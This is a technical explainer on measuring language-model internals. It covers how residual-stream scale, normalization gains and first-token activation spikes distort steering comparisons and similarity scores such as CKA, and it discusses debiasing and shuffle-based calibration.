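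Equivalent models could differ in these ways, but related models often differ less. Sweeney found that 96.2% to 100% of channels kept their identity between Qwen2.5 or DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and others trained from the same base. Between separate training runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, only 0.5% to 3.1% of channels had a match that stayed stable across prompts. It is therefore reasonable to compare individual channels between a model and its fine-tuned version, but hardly between two generations of a model family.

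### Learned gains change what the next block receives

Raw residual-stream values also misrepresent a block's input, because the gains $\gamma$ enlarge some channels and shrink others. For example, with gains of 2, 0.1, 1 and 1, RMSNorm turns the toy hidden state (3, 4, 0, 0) into (2.4, 0.16, 0, 0). The second channel is the largest in the stream but only a fifteenth the size of the first at the block's input. If all hidden states have about the same length, channel $j$'s variance at the input is proportional to $\gamma_j^2\sigma_j^2$, where $\sigma_j^2$ is its raw variance, so ranking channels by input variance can give a completely different order from ranking them by raw variance.

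The gains also differ from layer to layer. *LayerRoPE* reports that standard language models encode depth in the size and direction of their gain vectors. The same hidden state could therefore reach an early block and a late one with its components in quite different proportions.

Recording activations after the normalization layer solves only part of the problem. Doubling the gain $\gamma_j$ and halving column $j$ of every matrix $W$ that takes the layer's output as input leaves each product $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ unchanged. The model therefore computes the same function, but the measured variance of channel $j$ quadruples. Only the product determines what the block does, so a researcher who wants to know how strongly the block weights a channel has to look at the product rather than at either factor alone.

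### How much length varies between tokens

So far the length has been a property of a layer. It also varies between tokens, and here model families seem to differ. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured hidden states three quarters of the way through seven models on ten collections of text. They report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean:

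| Model | Last token of each prompt | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 126% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 150% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 479% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 100% | 21.1% |

The activation lengths of last tokens vary little in Llama and Qwen but a great deal in Gemma, which Aparin and Gaintseva attribute to Gemma's extra normalization after each block. When they pool all prompt tokens, the order changes and Qwen varies most. The likely cause of the variation in Llama and Qwen is a spike in activation length at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, the spike has a length of about 3,040, while an ordinary token has a length of about 25. At those lengths, one spike in a 100-token text gives a coefficient of variation of about 545%. The figure for all tokens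 therefore depends mostly on the spike's length and the number of ordinary tokens.

The variability measured in Gemma models differs widely. On last tokens, it ranged from 17% for a collection of biomedical questions to 88% for one of scientific papers. But when Guda used 40 similar prompts that call for a one-token answer and averaged over layers, lengths varied by only 2.3% to 3.6% in seven models, including Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.5% to 7.3% for Falcon, Mistral, Llama and Qwen on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The prompts, the layers and the model all affect the coefficient, so two coefficients are comparable only if the prompts and layers match.

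A wider model can also have more uniform lengths simply because each length sums over more channels. If all $d$ activations were independent and normally distributed with the same variance, the coefficient of variation of the length would be about $1/\sqrt{2d}$, or 1.1% for 4,096 channels. Guda's measurements were 2.3 to 3.2 times this value and fell with width at close to the predicted rate.

The length of a hidden state may vary without reflecting the content of the text. To test this, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment (on two datasets) in all seven models. They gave one probe the raw hidden state, another the hidden state divided by its length, and a third only the length. Probes given only the length were 45% to 58% accurate, where guessing gives about 50%. The accuracy of probes on normalized hidden states was always within one percentage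 point of that on raw ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, probes for sentiment in film reviews from the SST-2 dataset were 92.5% accurate with raw hidden states, 92.4% with normalized ones and 53.4% with length alone.

This is good evidence that these concepts lie in the direction of the hidden state. It held even in Gemma, where the probes were weaker overall and the raw probe reached only 57.6% on TruthfulQA. The result doesn't show that length carries no information. Length clearly identifies the first token in many models, and the probes covered only three fairly broad concepts.

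Length also matters when someone intervenes in the computation. In a second experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva turned hidden states strongly towards a concept and varied only their length. At the original length, perplexity on ordinary text was 152 times the normal value. Making the hidden states 20% longer reduced it to 84 times. The effect on the target concept differed by at most 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried. This is consistent with the scale symmetry, because they stretched the hidden states at one layer without rescaling the outputs of later blocks.

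### A trend in steering that depended on the units

Steering adds a direction to a model's hidden state as it runs, to push its output towards a concept. Researchers usually state the strength in raw units, as a multiple of some vector. These numbers don't carry over between models. For one steering method, Dalili and colleagues list recommended strengths of 3 to 4 for Mistral-7B and 20 to 23 for Falcon-7B, two models of about the same size.

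In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (August 2026), Wu, Zhao and Chen showed how this can lead to a false conclusion. They audited 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. To steer towards Paris, for instance, they averaged the hidden states of sentences about Paris and subtracted the average for neutral sentences. They then added this vector $v$ while the model read neutral prompts. When they used the raw vector at a fixed strength and measured steering by the probability of the first target token, steering became steadily stronger from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B, which looked like an ability that emerges with size.

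At the fixed strength, the vector's length relative to the hidden state, $\lVert v\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$, varied between 0.12 and 0.27 across the Qwen3 models, so one model received more than twice the relative push of another. This ratio had no clear relation to model size, so it can't by itself explain an effect that rises steadily with size. Differences in relative strength were therefore only part of the problem.

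Wu and colleagues changed the length of the added vector to $c\lVert h\rVert$, a fixed fraction of the hidden state's length. They also changed the measure to how much steering raised the log-probability of the target (Paris) compared with a control (Tokyo), and they chose the layer and $c$ on some concepts, then tested them on others. A concept passed if its own direction favoured the target, the control's direction reversed the effect, and random directions did neither. The table shows the results for 24 concepts and the pass rates at one fixed setting, two thirds of the way through the model with $c=1$. The two pass rates come from different selection procedures, so they are not comparable row by row.

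| Model | Steering effect | Pass rate, chosen setting | Pass rate, fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +9.4 | 71% | 50% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +17.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | +6.9 | 79% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.2 | 79% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | +13.1 | 75% | 25% |

Steering worked at every model size, but its effect no longer showed a clear trend with size. The effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The last column looks more like a decline, even though it uses normalized units. All five models responded best to steering about 80% of the way through their layers, so the fixed layer was too early for each of them, and normalizing the units does little to correct for that.

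To find out which choice had produced the original trend, Wu and colleagues kept the new measure and tried all four combinations of raw or normalized units with a fixed or chosen setting. None gave a statistically significant trend. With raw units and a fixed setting, the slope was +0.22 (interval −0.02 to +0.62). They conclude that the illusion occurs only when all three choices (the units, the measure and the setting) are combined, and that correcting any one of them removes it, in the sense that the slope is no longer statistically significant. But this interval barely includes zero, so it is weak evidence that raw units are harmless once the measure is right.

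The corrected slope doesn't show that size is irrelevant to steering either. Wu and colleagues estimate that they would need three to four times as many concepts or models to rule out a rise of 0.3 per doubling. They also computed their interval by resampling concepts, so it doesn't cover how much results might vary between training runs of the same size. That variation could be large, since the effects in the table differ by up to 10 between neighbouring models, while a slope of 0.31 adds up to about 1.4 over the whole range of sizes.

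Adding a vector scaled to the same fraction of each model's hidden-state length is a fairer comparison than adding the same raw vector, but it doesn't guarantee an equal effect, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Outlier dimensions are one reason. Suppose one model's hidden states have a length of 25, and a second model's have the same content plus one channel that always sits at 50. The second model's hidden states have a length of about 56, so the same fraction adds a vector more than twice as long, even though the part that varies with the text is the same size in both models.

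## What do similarity scores such as CKA respond to?

A model with 4,096 channels and one with 7,168 can both place "cat" close to "dog" and far from "bridge", even though their hidden states have different dimensions and can't be subtracted from each other. The matrix of inner products between hidden states, $XX^{\top}$, records this kind of arrangement. It has one row and one column per input, whatever the model's width, and rotating the residual stream leaves it unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, used this matrix to build centered kernel alignment (CKA), which has become the most common similarity score for neural networks.

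### Five scores and their formulas

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the data matrices of two models for the same $n$ inputs, with the column means already subtracted. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

Linear CKA compares two models' activations on the same inputs, stored as matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input and each column centered. It equals the cosine similarity between $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$ when each is written out as one long vector, so it measures how similar the pattern of inner products between inputs is in the two models.

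Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of channels in one model that correlates as strongly as possible with a weighted sum of channels in the other. It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on:

$$\rho_i=\max_{a_i,\,b_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa_i,\,Yb_i),\qquad \mathrm{CCA}(X,Y)=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i ,$$

where $p$ is the width of the narrower model. The score measures how well linear combinations of one model's channels predict those of the other.

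Orthogonal Procrustes distance measures what remains after the best possible rotation of one model onto the other:

$$d^2(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_* .$$

The last term contains the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The right-hand form also works for models of different widths. Ding and colleagues first scale both matrices to a Frobenius norm of 1, so $d^2$ lies between 0 and 2.

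Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It computes a distance (or similarity) for every pair of inputs in each model and correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\bigl(\{d_X(i,j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d_Y(i,j)\}_{i<j}\bigr).$$

A high value means that pairs far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. The researcher chooses both the distance measure and the type of correlation.

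Mutual nearest neighbours counts how many of an input's $k$ closest inputs are the same in both models. If $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the two sets of neighbours, then

$$\mathrm{MNN}_k(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\lvert N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)\rvert}{k}.$$

This is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common.

| Score | Shift | Overall scale | Rotation | Any invertible linear map | Most sensitive to |
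|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | ignored | ignored | ignored | changes the score | the few directions with the most variance |
| CCA | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored | noise in directions with little variance |
| Procrustes, after centring and scaling | ignored | ignored | ignored | changes the score | directions with much variance, but less so than CKA |
| RSA with Euclidean distance and ranks | ignored | ignored | ignored | changes the score | channels that dominate the distances |
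| Mutual nearest neighbours with Euclidean distance | ignored | ignored | ignored | changes the score | small differences among close inputs, and the choice of $k$ |

The last two rows depend on the measure chosen. If RSA uses the Pearson correlation between hidden states instead of their distance, a rotation changes the score, because this correlation subtracts each hidden state's mean over its channels. Klabunde and colleagues note that neighbour scores usually use cosine similarity, in which case adding the same vector to every hidden state can change which states are neighbours.

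### How CKA weights directions

CKA and CCA differ mainly in how much each direction counts. Let $\lambda_i$ be the squared singular values of $X$, and let $u_i$ be the matching unit vectors, which have one entry per input and record where each input lies along component $i$. Let $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ be the same for $Y$. Kornblith and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} .$$

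Without the weights $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$, the numerator is the sum of the squared canonical correlations. CCA therefore counts a direction that carries a millionth of the variance as much as the direction that carries the most. In CKA, a shared component with ten times the variance of another in both models contributes a hundred times as much to the numerator.

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. It was in 99.3% of cases with CKA, 15.1% with the best variant of CCA, and 22.2% with CKA's numerator alone, which lacks the division that removes overall scale. This result helped make CKA popular, but it is weak evidence about how the scores compare on language models. When the team repeated the test on transformers, every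 score did reasonably well, and one of the CCA scores was slightly better than linear CKA.

### A shared spike pushes CKA towards 1

CKA ignores overall scale but is still sensitive to extreme activations. A common factor multiplies every $\lambda_i$ equally and cancels, whereas a massive activation enlarges one $\lambda_i$ and leaves the others unchanged. If the first component dominates in both models, all other terms become negligible and CKA reduces to $(u_1\cdot v_1)^2$, the squared cosine between the two models' first components (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, 2022).

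Suppose two models read the same text of $n$ tokens, and both have a spike at position 0. In each model, the first component then separates that token from all the others. After centring and scaling to length 1, it is

$$u_1=v_1=\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}}\,\Bigl(1-\frac1n,\ -\frac1n,\ \dots,\ -\frac1n\Bigr).$$

The vector depends only on the number of tokens and the position of the spike, so $(u_1\cdot v_1)^2$ is still 1 even if the spikes lie in different channels, point in different directions and differ in size. CKA therefore approaches 1 regardless of how the models process the rest of the text.

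How close it gets depends on the size of the spike. Let $A$ be the spike's squared size after centring, and let $R$ be the total for everything else, spread evenly over $r$ directions. If both models have the same $A$, $R$ and $r$ but are otherwise completely unrelated, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{A^2}{A^2+R^2/r}.$$

With LLaMA2-7B's numbers from earlier and $r=20$, this is above 0.99999 for a text of 100 tokens and 0.996 for one of 4,096 tokens. In the longer text, the spike accounts for only about 78% of the total squared size, but the other 4,095 tokens hardly affect the result because CKA squares these amounts. A matrix that contains many texts gives the same result, since a model's spike is nearly the same vector in every text.

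The variance measurements above showed that dominant components of this kind are common. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also found that just one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations there.

The effect on a published CKA value depends on which tokens went into it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 language models at the last input token, which leaves out position 0. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) stacks the activations of all non-padding tokens, and a matrix built this way includes the first token of every text unless someone removes it. (That study records activations inside the blocks instead of the residual stream. Some of those come straight after a normalization layer, which limits how long any one token's vector can be.)

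Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) took another precaution in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They dropped the five channels with the most variance before using CKA to compare GPT-2's hidden states for clean and corrupted text. This is reasonable within one model, where both matrices share coordinates. Between models, it would make the score depend on how each model's stream happens to be rotated, and avoiding that dependence is one of CKA's main advantages.

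Nguyen and colleagues studied the same mechanism in image networks. In very deep or wide networks, CKA had rated long runs of neighbouring layers as nearly identical. They traced this to a small group of images with very large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed the pattern in all three runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

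Separately trained image networks looked unlike each other in these layers because the dominant images differed from run to run. In language models, the spike is nearly always on the first token, so the same mechanism should make separately trained models look alike.

### A spike in only one model pushes it towards 0

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when two sets of hidden states are identical except that some of the points in one set have moved. As the distance moved grows, linear CKA approaches

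$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar x_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)},$$

where $S$ is the smaller of the two groups (moved or unmoved), $\rho$ is its share of the points, $\bar x_S$ is its original mean, and PR is the participation ratio of the original data. Only the relative position of the groups matters, so it makes no difference which one moved. For one ordinary token out of 100 and a participation ratio of 20, the limit is $\frac1{99}\times\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.05.

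This case can easily arise with language models, because whether a spike appears and how large it is can depend on the BOS marker or on training choices that hardly affect predictions. Two models could therefore process 99 tokens identically and still have a CKA of 0.05 because only one has a spike at the first token.

Scores that use only the order of distances are much less exposed. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, propose the triplet similarity index. It is the fraction of triplets $(i,j,k)$ for which both models agree on whether input $i$ is closer to $j$ or to $k$:

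$$\mathrm{TSI}(X,Y)=P\bigl[\,\mathrm{sign}(d_X(i,j)-d_X(i,k))=\mathrm{sign}(d_Y(i,j)-d_Y(i,k))\,\bigr].$$

A score of 0.8 means that the models agree on 80% of such comparisons, and unrelated models agree on about half. With Euclidean distance, the score stays the same when activations are shifted, rotated or uniformly rescaled. An extreme input can affect only the triplets it belongs to, however far away it lies. In a sample of 100 tokens, each token belongs to 3% of all triplets, so a single token can change the score by at most 0.03.

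The table shows four scores for a text of 100 tokens, based on the size of LLaMA2-7B's spike and the assumption that the other variation spreads evenly over 20 directions. The Procrustes distance $d$ appears as a similarity, $1-d^2/2$, so that readers can compare it with the other scores.

| Score | Unrelated models, both with a spike at position 0 | Identical models, except that only one has the spike |
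|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Procrustes similarity | at least 0.99 | about 0.2 |
| RSA with Euclidean distance and ranks | about 0.06 | about 0.96 |
| Triplet similarity (0.5 if unrelated) | about 0.51 | at least 0.97 |

CKA and Procrustes both rank the two cases in the wrong order. Procrustes is less affected by a shared spike because it weights directions by their variance, while CKA weights them by the square of their variance. This difference matters more for longer text. With 4,096 tokens, a shared spike alone guarantees a Procrustes similarity of only about 0.78, while CKA is still at 0.996. CCA would change very little in either case, since a shared spike adds one perfect correlation to an average over hundreds or thousands. But CCA needs far more inputs than channels, and this text has too few.

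Soares and colleagues tested the same weakness experimentally. They moved 2% of the points in a set in random directions and compared the result with the original. They did this with both 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions and 10,000 hidden states from an image model. CKA fell almost to zero as the points were moved farther, although the other 98% had not moved. The triplet score stayed close to its guaranteed minimum, which is 0.94 for the 1,000 points. Two variants of CCA also declined, but less than CKA.

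The mutual nearest neighbours score also fell almost to zero, which is surprising because it compares only close inputs. Soares and colleagues attribute this to choosing neighbours by dot product. A point with very large activations has a very large dot product with any point on its side of the origin, so it counts as a close neighbour of points that are far from it. With 20 extreme points among 1,000, and about half of them on the same side as a given ordinary point, the extreme points can fill most or all of that point's list of ten neighbours. Under Euclidean distance, the same 20 points would be far from everything else and would hardly appear in any list.

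Estimating the triplet score also takes little compute. About 18,500 randomly chosen triplets give an estimate within 0.01 of the exact value with 95% confidence, however large the dataset is.

Using ranks limits the influence of a few extreme inputs, but not of a few extreme channels. If an outlier dimension varies widely across all tokens, it determines most distances and therefore their order. Three channels determined nearly all the differences in Euclidean distance in layer 9 of GPT-2, so the triplet score there would mostly measure whether another model orders the tokens as those channels do.

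The triplet score can also miss differences in relative distance. Soares and colleagues give the example of four points on a line at 0, 1, $D$ and $D+2$, where $D$ is very large. If the last point moves to $D+1$, every triplet keeps its order and the score stays at 1. Their second index, which compares the distance between one pair of points with the distance between a separate pair, falls to 1/3.

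### CKA can change while the model's answers stay almost the same

Spikes arise unintentionally in training, but researchers can also change CKA deliberately. Davari and colleagues took an image network's hidden states for 10,000 training images, from the last layer before the output, and shifted a group of them in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted states quickly fell towards 0, even though the same linear classifier could sort both sets with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the hidden state of a single image had a similar effect but required a much larger shift.

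Davari and colleagues then retrained the network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. The original network was 85.9% accurate, compared with 85.5% for a version whose layers looked as similar as possible and 85.4% for one whose layers looked as different as possible. They also made the grid of CKA values between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a sword. In the network whose layers had become similar, they found that training had moved the activations for some images of one class far away from the rest, which is the mechanism their theorem describes, although they had not specified this change in training.

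Replacing the inner product in CKA with a function that decreases with distance made it more flexible but left it about as easy to manipulate. This version was robust to a shifted group only when tuned to very short distances, a setting that Kornblith and colleagues had already found less informative.

These were image networks, and the researchers changed them deliberately. They note that many of these changes may not occur in ordinary applications. But people have begun to use CKA where someone could have a motive to manipulate it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes three methods that use CKA to decide whether one language model derives from another. A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin might be able to lower the CKA score by moving a few hidden states.

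### Which scores track behaviour

CKA's preference for large directions matters even when no input is extreme. Ding and colleagues took hidden states from BERT and deleted their principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random starts. For the last layer, they compared this point with the accuracy of a sentiment probe, which began at 80% (chance is 50%):

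| Score | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Projection-weighted CCA is a variant of CCA that gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the first model's activations. Ding and colleagues summarize CKA's result as a failure to detect changes outside the top ten components. The figure is slightly less extreme in the last layer, where deleting 97% of the 768 components leaves about 23. Even so, a probe can lose more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA shows a larger difference than it does between two random starts.

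The CCA variant did better here but has the opposite fault. It placed layer 7 of one BERT model further from layer 7 of another, trained from a different random start, than from any other layer of its own network. CKA distinguished layer 7 of another model from layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes was in between, needing a gap of four or five layers to do so.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that two models have identical components, but their singular values are (10, 2) in one and (10, 0.1) in the other, so the second direction has shrunk to a twentieth of its size. CCA gives a perfect score of 1 because it ignores the size of every direction. CKA gives 0.9992 because it depends on the fourth powers of the singular values, so the largest value dominates. The Procrustes similarity is 0.982, which is still high but about 20 times as far from 1 as the CKA score.

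For their main test, Ding and colleagues correlated each score's distances with the gaps in ability between the networks. The table shows their results for language models, as rank correlations:

| What varied | Ability | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Random start and layer | Probe for whether a sentence answers a question | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
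| Random start and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Random seeds in training and fine-tuning | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Random seeds in training and fine-tuning | Accuracy on numbers | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

CKA is best at tracking differences between layers, and the CCA variant is best at detecting deleted components. Procrustes is never the worst of the three, which is the main argument for using it when the kind of difference is not known in advance. However, its average is only slightly higher (0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for the CCA variant).

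The fourth row is the most useful for an audit. The fine-tuned models performed almost equally well on familiar data, but distances computed only on familiar data still gave some indication of which models would fail on unfamiliar sentences. This result is not reliable, though, because the correlation nearly vanished for all three scores in the last two rows.

Ding and colleagues did not test neighbour scores or the triplet index, and a score that is less sensitive to outliers does not necessarily track behaviour well. Soares and colleagues offer a little evidence from three CLIP models of increasing size, which match images with captions. Accuracy at recognizing images rose from 63.3% to 68.1% and then 75.4%. The triplet and neighbour scores between each model's image and caption vectors also rose at both steps, while CKA fell at the second. However, the largest model is also the only one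 with wider vectors (768 channels instead of 512), and width alone can change CKA.

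## How similar do two unrelated models look?

A CKA of 0.7 between two models means little without a null baseline, which is the score the same method gives when there is no relationship to find. For many similarity scores, this baseline is well above 0, and it depends on the width of the models, the number of inputs and the number of layers compared. A score of 0.7 can therefore be far above the baseline for one pair of models and below it for another.

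### Why independent noise can have a CKA of 0.976

In an extreme example, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* compares two matrices of independent random numbers, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, the size that 200 prompts and a wide model would produce. Their linear CKA is 0.976 even though the matrices are unrelated.

The high score comes from the diagonal of $XX^{\top}$. Each diagonal entry is an input's inner product with itself, which is about 8,192 if the random numbers have a variance of 1. The other entries compare different inputs and typically have a magnitude of only about 90 (the square root of 8,192), because random vectors with many channels are almost perpendicular. The 200 diagonal entries therefore account for 97.6% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. CKA is the cosine similarity between two such matrices, and both have nearly the same diagonal,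 so the score is 0.976 even though their other entries are unrelated.

For independent, normally distributed data with $d$ channels in each model and $n$ inputs, the expected CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. Real hidden states do not spread evenly over their channels. For them, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all random pairings of the inputs (this is a different Shi from the one who studied Qwen3-4B):

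$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)\,\mathrm{PR}(Y)}}{n-1},$$

where PR is the participation ratio. The random matrices above have a participation ratio of about 194, close to the maximum of 199. Two models with a participation ratio of 20 would have a baseline of only 0.10 on 200 prompts, however many channels they have. Width thus raises the baseline only if the hidden states spread into the extra channels.

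The correction is to leave out each item's similarity with itself. Write $K=XX^{\top}$ and $L=YY^{\top}$, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the sums of their $i$-th rows without the diagonal entries. Song and colleagues derived this unbiased estimate of the numerator of CKA in 2012:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\Bigl[\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}L_{ij}-\frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i a_i b_i+\frac{\bigl(\sum_i a_i\bigr)\bigl(\sum_i b_i\bigr)}{(n-1)(n-2)}\Bigr].$$

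The first term multiplies matching off-diagonal entries and adds them up. The other two do the work of centring, which would otherwise mix the diagonal back into the rest of the matrix. Debiased CKA uses this estimate throughout:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{deb}}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_u(L,L)}} .$$

On the same random matrices, the score falls from 0.976 to 0.001. Shi and colleagues prove that its average over random pairings is exactly 0, with a typical deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, or 0.007 for 200 inputs, so individual scores can be slightly negative.

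Related models also have inflated scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that when two models share part of their signal, their measured CKA approaches 1 as both models get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed. This happens even if their CKA would be, say, 0.25 with unlimited inputs.

### Chance levels of other scores

Gröger and colleagues find that the baseline of CKA and similar spectral scores is of order $d/n$, as long as the width is small compared with the number of inputs. Mutual nearest neighbours behaves differently. If the models are unrelated, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in one model has a chance of $k/(n-1)$ of being among its neighbours in the other, so the expected score is

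$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{MNN}_k=\frac{k}{n-1}.$$

With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01 for any width. Linear CKA on independent, normally distributed data with 4,096 channels would be about 0.80 for the same number of inputs. Simulations by Gröger and colleagues show that other scores have their own patterns:

| Score | Level for independent random data |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | rises towards 1 as width grows |
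| Debiased CKA | 0 on average |
| Procrustes similarity | rises with width |
| Average CCA | highest when width is about equal to the number of inputs |
| Projection-weighted CCA | near its maximum once width reaches the number of inputs |
| RSA with ranks | close to 0 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | $k/(n-1)$ |

Depth inflates scores as well. Researchers seldom know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every layer of the first with every layer of the second and report the best match. The highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. If the chance scores have mean $\mu$ and random fluctuations of size $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ layer pairs is at most

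$$\mu+C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

with $C$ a constant. The bound on the excess grows slowly. It is only about 27% larger for two models of 80 and 40 layers (3,200 pairs) than for two models of 12 layers each (144 pairs). Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, which makes the effective number of comparisons smaller. But deeper models are usually wider too, so both effects push their scores up.

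### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct both effects by measuring the baseline instead of deriving it. They shuffle the rows of one model, so that its hidden state for one input sits next to the other model's hidden state for a different input. Shuffling leaves each model's variances, widths and distances as they were and destroys only the pairing. The procedure for a best-layer score is as follows:

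1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$.
2. Draw a random order of the inputs and apply it to every layer of the second model.
3. Recompute all the scores and keep the maximum again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random orders, $K$ times in all. At least 200 is advisable.
5. Sort the $K$ shuffled maxima together with $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$, from smallest to largest. The threshold $\tau$ is the value at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$. For $K=200$ and $\alpha=0.05$, that is the 191st of 201.
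6. Report the calibrated score and the p-value:

$$T_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\mathrm{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right),\qquad p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffled maxima}\ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{K+1}.$$

To calibrate a single pair of layers, the researcher leaves out the maximum. A raw score of 0.9 with a threshold of 0.8 and a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.2 both become 0.5. Taking the maximum inside each shuffle, as in step 3, matters because unrelated deep models still scored too high when Gröger and colleagues calibrated every layer pair separately and took the maximum afterwards. For a single pair of layers, calibrated CKA was close to debiased CKA, which is a useful check because the two methods work so differently.

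Shuffling doesn't protect against massive activations, however. As shown above, two otherwise unrelated models have a CKA of almost exactly 1 if they read the same 100-token text and both have a spike at position 0. A shuffle moves one model's spike to a different token 99 times out of 100, so the threshold stays near 0 and the calibrated score stays near 1. This score is correct in a sense, because both models do mark the first token, but it doesn't measure how similar the models are on the other 99. Debiased CKA is safer with a single text. It leaves out the diagonal entries, which contain nearly all of the spike's size, so the two models score close to 0 on average. If the matrix holds several texts, however, the spikes' inner products with each other lie off the diagonal and push debiased CKA back towards 1.

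According to Gröger and colleagues, the p-value is valid only if the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every pairing would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. For grouped data, they recommend shuffles that keep the groups intact. Here, if the matrix contains many texts, a researcher can do this by swapping tokens only with tokens at the same position in other texts. The spikes then stay aligned in every shuffle, so they raise both the threshold and the observed score.

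### Do models converge on one representation?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one learns from images and another from text. They gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then measured mutual nearest neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models. CKA supported the claim much less. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes their remark that it showed "a very weak trend of alignment".

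Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 image-caption pairs with 204 pairs of a vision and a language model. For each score, they correlated the best-layer value with the language model's ability, before and after calibration:

| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
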